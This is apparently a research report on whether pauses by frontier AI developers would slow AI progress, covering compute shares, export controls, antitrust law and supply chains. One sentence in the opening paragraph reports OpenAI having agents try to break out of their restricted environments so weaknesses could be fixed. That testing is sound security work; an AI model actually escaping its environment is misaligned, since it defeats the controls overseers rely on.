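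The second pause began on 20 September. It covered training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI didn't disclose that training had resumed until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

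Anthropic's delay is longer but affects only one stage of training. It postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, which means making models behave as intended. Customers can still use all its current models. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic has also held back one frontier model from full internal use and suspended the general release of new ones. Its smaller research runs continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

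By early December, both of OpenAI's pauses were over. Anthropic still planned to start pre-training in January, but Amodei had said he would extend the delay if security and alignment hadn't improved enough.

### What rivals did in the same weeks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Anthropic was preparing its delay or had already begun it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a secondary source, reports Google's claim that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same period.

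These releases show that other developers kept going, but not that they gained anything from the pauses. Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before OpenAI stopped, and Google had probably done most of its work on Neon before November. A rival that started a 100-day training run on the first day of a six-week delay would have been less than halfway through when the delay ended. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs grow by only about 20% in six weeks and 5% in 11 days. There is also no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic gave up chips or engineers, which a halt of several years might release to rivals.

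Opinions differ on how much even Anthropic lost. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in a race, while Lifland was estimating overall progress at a company whose other research continues.

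Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected, though, that Anthropic had just finished pre-training one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

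In a longer case of restraint in 2026, Anthropic held back the release of Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, made a similar advance in hacking skills, which supports the view that a close rival can catch up within months. But OpenAI already had its own frontier programme, so the case is little evidence about developers further behind.

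### Four years of chip restrictions

In October 2022 the US banned the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the new limits, and the US banned that too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20. In December 2024 the US added high-bandwidth memory to its controls, which made it harder for Huawei to replace the missing chips. Chinese companies could still rent banned chips abroad until the rules on overseas data centres changed in November 2026.

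DeepSeek, for example, reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in early 2025, worth about $1 billion. Amodei estimated that this was within a factor of two or three of the major US developers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. That seems to understate the gap. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had about eight to ten times as much computing power at the end of 2024, even counting every DeepSeek chip as a full H100. Amodei may have been thinking of smaller US fleets or only of chips used for training.

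The gap has since grown. If DeepSeek still has those Hoppers and receives all the Ascend chips for its planned data centre, it will have about 130,000 H100e. OpenAI should have more than 5 million by the end of 2026, nearly 40 times as many. This comparison leaves out any chips DeepSeek rents or has acquired without disclosure, but it would need a great many of them to return to the 2024 ratio.

Chinese models haven't fallen nearly as far behind. They have stayed roughly half a year behind on most measures, and in November Amodei wrote that American developers were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

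Critics can therefore argue that the controls have failed, since four years of restrictions haven't produced a larger lag. Supporters can reply that the controls were never tight, because Chinese companies could turn to smugglers and data centres abroad. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory also delayed the effect of the memory controls, so Chinese developers may feel them much more in 2027 than they have so far.

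Copying and distillation may also partly explain the stable lag. If so, the lag is better evidence of how fast ideas spread than of how much computing power Chinese developers need.

China's record under the chip controls shows that developers can keep releasing good models for years with a small fraction of the leaders' chips. Their training runs have been much smaller, however, so chip shortages seem to reduce the scale of frontier work without ending it. The record can't show how much the controls slowed China, because nobody can observe how it would have done without them.

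### When one developer's chips go to another

Chips can move quickly between competitors. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone is almost half as large as SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025. It could finish a 5e26 FLOP run in about 50 days under the standard assumptions.

Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying far more than the usual price. If the $15 billion covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $50,000 per H100e a year, more than three times what OpenAI's 2026 computing budget implies. The real figure is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2. Still, a developer with enough money got a complete data centre from a direct competitor without having to wait for one to be built.

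SpaceXAI could lease computing capacity to Anthropic because it was expanding Colossus 2. If Anthropic stopped training and cancelled the lease, that capacity would return to SpaceXAI, one of the firms most likely to continue training.

### How many runs the leaders' chips could support

OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15% to 20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. That is 2.4 to 3.2 million H100e if 16 million were running. The table assumes that each 5e26 FLOP run uses 146,000 H100e for 100 days and each 5e27 FLOP run uses 1.46 million. The 2026 figures assume that both firms reach about 5 million H100e, as outside forecasts suggest.

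| Chips that become free | H100e | Simultaneous runs of 5e26 FLOP | Simultaneous runs of 5e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, end of 2025 | 2.4–3.2 million | 16–22 | 1–2 |
| Half (roughly the R&D share), end of 2025 | 1.2–1.6 million | 8–11 | At most 1 |
| All, end of 2026 | About 10 million | 68 | 6 |
| Half, end of 2026 | About 5 million | 34 | 3 |

The rows for half of the chips are more realistic if the leaders keep selling access to their current models. Half of even the end-of-2025 fleets would have room for at least eight repeats of Grok 4's training run at once, though in practice there would be fewer.

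Contracts are the main obstacle. A cloud provider can't rent chips to someone else while the original tenant has the right to them. The leaders would have to sublet the chips, if their contracts allow it, or agree with the owners to end the leases early. Both firms could also keep the chips for safety research or to resume training later.

Much of Anthropic's capacity would also be hard for others to use. The Trainium chips it rents from Amazon made up about a fifth of the two leaders' combined total at the end of 2025. A developer used to Nvidia chips would have to adapt its software before it could train on them, so Amazon's own laboratory would have a large advantage in using them. If Trainium chips also made up a fifth of the half used for R&D, the rest of that half could support seven to nine runs of 5e26 FLOP at once.

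How the chips are distributed across sites also matters. Colossus 1 could hold two such runs at once, and Amazon's Indiana campus, with 470,000 H100e, could hold three. But the leaders rent chips from several companies in many places, and some sites may be too small for such a run or have networks designed for serving users rather than training. A tenant with a smaller site could train for longer, so these limits would slow newcomers more often than exclude them.

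The largest US companies don't need the freed chips for a 5e26 run because they already have enough. Start-ups and smaller developers with experienced staff would benefit most, and they would also pay less if the chips came onto the market. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of a 30% rise in rental prices in 2026, and prices would probably fall without their demand.

The leaders' share of the world's AI computing may grow before they stop. In a simple illustration, Epoch supposes that the two leaders have 20% of that computing and increase it a third faster than everyone else. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If they stopped then, rivals would have few chips of their own, and whether anyone carried on would depend largely on what happened to the leaders' chips.

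### How soon someone would take the lead

Many opponents of a unilateral halt expect rivals to take the lead within months. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios. The argument is hard to dispute when the rivals are other American firms. Google was close behind the leaders and kept releasing frontier models through the autumn. It might need only weeks to take the lead if they stopped, and it has the chips to extend it.

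The argument is weaker for China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in the ability to push the frontier forward independently. The half-year lag shows only how quickly Chinese developers can follow.

Whether China would catch up depends on how long the halt lasts. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right about the time needed, China would catch up during any halt long enough to make AI safe, even if its progress slowed considerably. If China were six months behind, it probably wouldn't catch up during a three-month halt.

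Some people go further and expect Chinese progress to slow as soon as American progress does. *America First*, a Substack essay from summer 2026, argues that if Chinese developers mostly copy the leaders, the US could slow AI worldwide without a treaty. It acknowledges that the argument is speculative, and it cites little more than social-media posts and one researcher's rough estimate of what Kimi K3 owed to American models. It proposes measuring what share of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models, which nobody seems to have measured well yet.

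Chinese developers have also invented techniques that American ones now use, as *America First* acknowledges, and they can improve models through reinforcement learning without a teacher model. They would probably slow down rather than stop. The essay also considers what would happen if American firms delayed public releases but kept improving their models internally. That would deprive followers of new models to copy while preserving the American lead. If the leaders stopped training instead, their lead would shrink.

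On the British government's tests of hacking skills, open-weight models were closer to the frontier in July 2026 than in 2025. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes that Chinese developers have already begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. The test results don't show this so far, but the newest safeguards may be too recent to have affected them.

### Whether one halt would lead to others

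All these forecasts assume that rivals and governments would behave much as they do now. Amodei gives a reason to doubt this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few did, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best when the leading company sets the example.

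In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, OpenAI made the same promise, and a White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Mowshowitz says neither company has fully kept its promise, because giving evaluators the access employees have would expose trade secrets. Stopping training is far more expensive than admitting evaluators, so rivals have more reason not to copy a company that stops.

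OpenAI's response to Anthropic's delay fits this pattern. A few hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News. They called for restraint across the field less than two weeks after Google released its latest model. Amodei doesn't want a full halt either. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

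Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead. This would limit the damage if the attempt failed. The plan requires the US government to commit to a pause first, and Bessent's remarks suggest that the present administration wouldn't.

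Governments can still interrupt the leaders' work. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. These measures affected access to finished models. They are evidence that US officials will act when a model alarms them, and they might be more alarmed if a leader halted its work and cited a grave danger. Competition law also affects whether firms could agree among themselves to stop.

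### What would happen when a halt ended

A halt might also be followed by a sudden jump. If chip makers kept selling while developers stopped training, chips would accumulate, and developers could use them all at once when the halt ended. The world's AI computing capacity has been multiplying by about 2.5 to 3 each year. If that growth continued through a two-year halt, a developer with the same share of the world's chips as before could then start a run six to nine times as large as its last one. Better training methods might make that run more productive still.

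The jump would recover only part of the lost growth. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, they would have become 25 times as large over the same two years. Chip sales might also stop growing without the leaders, who are among the most important sources of demand. A developer would have no experience with runs of intermediate size, and a run nine times as large as anything it had tried could easily fail.

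Even so, firms that stop don't necessarily lose their position permanently. Anthropic leases some of its TPUs for five years, so it could return from a two-year halt with a large fleet and perhaps most of its staff. A small developer that took the lead in the meantime might keep it only until the former leaders resumed. Google would be much harder to overtake because it would be adding chips every quarter.

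### How many would carry on

If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, the record of 2026 suggests that Google is the only developer that would almost certainly continue at the frontier, with runs of 5e26 FLOP or more. SpaceXAI would regain chips it now rents out, and Meta already has enough of its own, so three developers is a reasonable count. The leaders' former chips could also let several start-ups train at 5e26 FLOP, depending on the contracts. Experience with export controls suggests that four to six Chinese developers would carry on too, but with runs below 1e26 FLOP unless they obtained many more chips.

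## How much of the world is reached by rules on a few firms and cloud providers

OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15% to 20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, so if those two stopped, others would still be using most of the chips. An agreement could include more developers. Governments could also regulate the cloud companies that rent out chips, or the few manufacturers that supply them. The share of the world each approach covers depends on whether one counts the users of chips, their owners or their makers.

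### Shares that overlap

At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing used about 38% of the world's running AI chips. Five hyperscalers owned 71% of all AI computing, according to Epoch AI, and King puts the share of US-headquartered cloud providers at about 80%. Adding these shares would count many chips twice. For example, a chip that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents is in both of the first two, which together come to 109%. The developers' share is also of about 16 million H100e in operation, while King's is of the 20 million sold.

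A rule that reached all five hyperscalers and all five developers would cover 74% to 78% of the world's AI computing, counting each chip once. The hyperscalers' 71% already includes most of the chips that Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory, OpenAI and Anthropic used. SpaceX's fleet adds three percentage points, and CoreWeave, which hosts some of OpenAI's work, adds at most four.

King's 80% is 16 million of 20 million H100e. The other 4 million are enough on paper for about 27 simultaneous runs of 5e26 FLOP, at 146,000 H100e each, but American law can easily reach most of them. King gets her 16 million by subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services. Meta's 2.3 million, SpaceX's 0.6 million and the 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made itself add up to 4.1 million, almost exactly the amount left over, so two American companies own about 70% of it.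 Her 16 million, however, includes a category of "other" buyers, some of them foreign.

Calculating the remainder by ownership is more useful here. The hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX own about 78% of the total, which leaves 4.4 million H100e for everyone else, enough in theory for 30 training runs. About 1.2 million of those H100e are in China. Smaller clouds, governments, laboratories and other companies around the world hold the other 3.2 million.

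### Why 30 runs on paper are far fewer in practice

Most of these owners are small. CoreWeave cites an estimate suggesting that it had more chips than the next 15 specialist clouds in the US and Europe combined. If so, those 15 had fewer than 57,000 H100e each on average at the end of 2025. A company with 57,000 would need more than eight months for a training run of 5e26 FLOP, even if it used every chip.

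The chips are already in use for serving users and other work, so anyone starting a large training run would have to outbid the current customers or wait for their contracts to end. Nobody has published a figure for how many chips could be freed this way. If a quarter could, there would be enough for seven runs, or for three or four if half of those chips were at sites too small for such a run.

Site size matters because the chips in a training run must exchange results constantly. Even a nine-month run of 5e26 FLOP needs the equivalent of 54,000 H100 chips working together. Outside the big American companies, only a few known sites have that many, such as Huawei's Horinger site and the rented clusters in Johor. An actor without a large site would have to link several smaller ones.

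### Training across distant sites

Developers can split a training run across sites by giving each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. After each step, the sites average the changes to their copies. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange moves about two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. A large run can have a million steps, so the exchanges alone would take about five years. If the sites train separately for 100 steps before each exchange, the total exchange time falls to under three weeks. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

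Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on computers that contributors provided on three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which works out at 6e22 FLOP. In March 2026, a group called Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens using computers connected over the ordinary internet. That is about 4.8e23 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the gap is now closer to ten thousandfold.

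Companies with fast private links between their data centres have used far more compute in multi-site training. Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several data centres in 2023, with an estimated 5e25 FLOP. OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once, and the hardware evidence implies between 1.2e26 and 5.6e26 FLOP. Neither company has said how far apart the sites were. A rich company, and perhaps a state, could therefore easily avoid a rule that applied to each site separately, but volunteers with scattered chips are still far from the frontier.

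### Laws that apply above a threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says such duties raise the minimum standard for all developers in a coordinated way. The Act's duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so they could reach all twelve active developers with a model estimated above the threshold.

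The threshold misses some good models, such as Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8e24 FLOP to train. The European Commission can add a smaller model to the list, but it has to notice the model first. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military or national-security purposes, such as a frontier model that the American or Chinese government might train for its armed forces. It doesn't bind developers that keep their models out of Europe, so Huawei or ByteDance could train a frontier model for the Chinese market alone without having to comply.

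US state laws cover fewer companies. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a revenue threshold. Both laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI almost certainly exceed both of California's thresholds, and Meta probably does too.

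A revenue threshold exempts small companies from paperwork, but also well-funded start-ups. A new company of former OpenAI or Anthropic engineers could raise billions of dollars and train a model with more than 1e26 FLOP before it had $500 million in revenue. No public estimate puts a Chinese developer's training compute above 1e26 FLOP, so the compute threshold seems to exclude all Chinese developers.

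These laws make developers describe and manage the risks of the models they train. That could help a government decide when to call for a halt, but none of the laws would stop a training run.

### The White House accord and promises by developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The signatories include every developer at or near the frontier. At the end of 2025 they owned or rented at most 54% of the world's AI computing, and probably a little less, because some of the chips Anthropic rents belong to Google and may be counted twice.

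The accord leaves out every Chinese company, as well as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, which together owned about 7 million H100e. If the accord became an agreement to halt, Microsoft and Amazon would have enough chips and money to continue, and they could recruit engineers from the companies that had stopped. Both do belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share some safety information. Felstead lists the other members as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI and Nvidia are not on the list.

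A promise by one developer covers much less. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met those conditions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025. Anthropic used about 7%, so a delay in one of its training runs leaves an even larger share of that computing unaffected.

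### Whether American developers may agree to pause

Any developer may stop on its own, but an agreement to stop together is legally dangerous because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks much like one of these because the companies would promise each other not to develop or release products.

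The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how it is designed. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a contract with one another. Contracts between each company and a shared auditor carry a risk between the two, since one company's failed test would still limit what the others could do.

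Developers don't trust their rivals to stop, so they want binding promises, inspections and penalties for cheating. These features would make a pause work, but they also create legal trouble because they help prove that an agreement exists.

Courts might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. AI developers could reply that the danger from their products is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought them. Felstead thinks a court might listen to that, but the companies would risk years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state governments.

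A law requiring developers to stop at a certain point would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon. A smaller step would be official guidance on when a joint pause deserves a full hearing. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions asked the agencies to protect work on AI safety.

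Until that changes, the broadest halt that American developers can safely arrange among themselves is one in which each company decides separately to stop. This kind of halt is also the most likely to fail, because each company can resume whenever it likes.

### Rules on chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Export controls reach the actors that these company agreements leave out. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. In 2026, BIS dealt first with chips that Chinese companies bought through subsidiaries abroad, then with chips they rented abroad.

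The measure on subsidiaries, issued as guidance on 31 May, confirmed a licence requirement dating from November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement applies to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Some companies had come to doubt that the requirement applied after the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration.

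Chinese subsidiaries may have bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips during that year of uncertainty, according to an unnamed industry source in Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips*. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for the company because a letter from the Commerce Department had already told it that it needed a licence. The guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

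A new rule on rented chips, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies with headquarters in the same countries. It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

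A data centre needs a licence once it provides such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take 53 years to complete a frontier run of 5e26 FLOP, but about seven and a half months to complete a small, efficient run the size of Kimi K2.5's.

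Splitting a run across several sites doesn't avoid the limit either, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres linked to work as one pool, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A company might still rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites and use them for experiments. The rule also covers an intermediary that trains a model for a Chinese company. It exempts chips used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports them. That exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, and inspectors may find it hard to tell whether a cluster that recommends TikTok videos is also training a language model.

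Unlike the May guidance, the November rule can reach chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission to start using them for large Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives Chinese tenants in Johor until about 17 February 2027, and what happens to their clusters then will be the first real test of the rule.

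### Whether cloud providers must know their customers

The November rule depends on checking who the customers are. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether Chinese companies own or control any of their customers, and keep records of the answers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes the supplier knew about the forbidden use. Host countries could help with the checks. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

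The new control seems to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips in data centres inside the US, where most of the chips are. BIS describes it as a control on overseas data centres, and a chip that never leaves the US isn't an export. A bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could choose not to report a customer it wanted to keep.

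The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It was still a bill in mid-November, and it will have to be reintroduced if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

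Without the Act, someone may challenge the November rule in court. BIS used to say that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Act, which suggests it thought it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says that supplying chips for data centres with mainly Chinese customers has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about this claim.

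Even a rule that survived in court would apply only to companies from certain countries. It would not restrict Google or Meta, or a French or Japanese company that wanted to keep training after a halt. To cover them, the US would need a law requiring cloud providers to refuse frontier training to everyone. Existing customer checks would help enforce such a law, but none is in progress.

### The few companies that make the parts

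A few companies further up the supply chain serve almost everyone. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors for the leading American chip designers and joins them to their memory, a step called packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US make the high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of these supplies went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

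| Component | Makers | Share used by the four American designers |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 80–85% after TSMC expanded in 2025 |
| Advanced processor wafers | Mainly TSMC | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 |

Memory and packaging are easier to control than advanced wafers, because almost all of their output goes into AI chips. Most advanced wafers become processors for phones, computers and network equipment, so a limit on wafers would have to distinguish AI chips from other chips. Memory is also already in short supply. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

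These companies have no real substitute outside China. Huawei's output in 2026 comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's, and other Chinese makers add perhaps another percentage point. TSMC and the three memory makers therefore supply the parts for at least 95% of new AI computing. No agreement among developers or cloud companies would cover nearly as much. TSMC and the memory makers also have some leverage over Huawei, which still uses stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory.

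The US already uses these factories to enforce its export rules. A chip factory must presume that an advanced processor needs a licence unless the US has approved or authorised its designer. The November rule left factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company. Holland & Knight warns that the rule will also disrupt legitimate designers in countries such as Israel unless they already have approval.

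### What control over suppliers can't do

Suppliers can't take back the chips they have sold, and the world may now have nearly 50 million H100e in operation. If all deliveries stopped tomorrow, the companies with large fleets could still train for some time. Google would have about 15 million H100e if its fleet tripled this year. A training run of 5e27 FLOP takes 1.46 million H100e running for 100 days. If the next year's run were five times as large, it would take about 7.3 million for the same period. Another fivefold increase the year after would require nearly all of Google's chips for nine months. Google could therefore train two more generations of frontier models and perhaps, with great difficulty, a third. SpaceX, with about 1.4 million H100e in September, would reach its limit on the first.

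A supply freeze would therefore stop frontier programmes from growing after a year or two, but would do little to prevent a single run. It would probably work best as a backup to a halt, since a company that broke the agreement would take longer to pull ahead.

Chinese factories would also become the only source of new AI chips. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei should make about a million H100e a year by 2028, very few compared with the chips already installed elsewhere. But if the freeze lasted ten years rather than two, China would have the time and a strong incentive to build more factories.

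The most serious weakness is that so much depends on the US government. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export Nvidia's H200 to China. Exporters must certify, among other things, that there are enough of the chips for American buyers and that the Chinese customer has adequate security. King reports a limit of 75,000 chips per customer. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so a company with a full allocation could finish a 5e26 FLOP run in about six and a half months. A single policy decision had thus made it possible for several Chinese companies to repeat Grok 4's training run legally in China, although Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips there.

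The AI Diffusion Rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and also controlled the export of some models' parameters, so it covered more than any rule now in force. The next administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November. Officials also disagreed about its replacement. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government.

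Export controls also don't cover domestic sales, so the US government can use them to keep chips from ByteDance but not from Google. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung also answer to the governments of Taiwan and South Korea, which might resist a freeze that would ruin their most valuable companies. If the US, Taiwan and South Korea all wanted to, they could use their control over suppliers to restrict nearly every actor. At present, the US uses this control mainly against China, and its policy changes often.

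### How many actors remain outside

The table shows which companies could probably still repeat a 5e26 FLOP run as coverage widens. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Who stops or refuses to help | Companies that could continue | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance, Huawei | 7 |
| The other signatories of the White House accord | Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance, Huawei | 4 |
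| US cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon | ByteDance, Huawei | 2 |
| Overseas data centres, under a fully enforced November rule | Huawei | 1 |

Alibaba and Tencent might belong in the first three rows, but there is less evidence about their chips. Once all the signatories stop, Microsoft and Amazon are the only companies that could still do runs of 5e27 FLOP, and no company could if the cloud companies stopped too. The Chinese state could still attempt one such run by pooling the country's chips, and no rule described here would prevent it.
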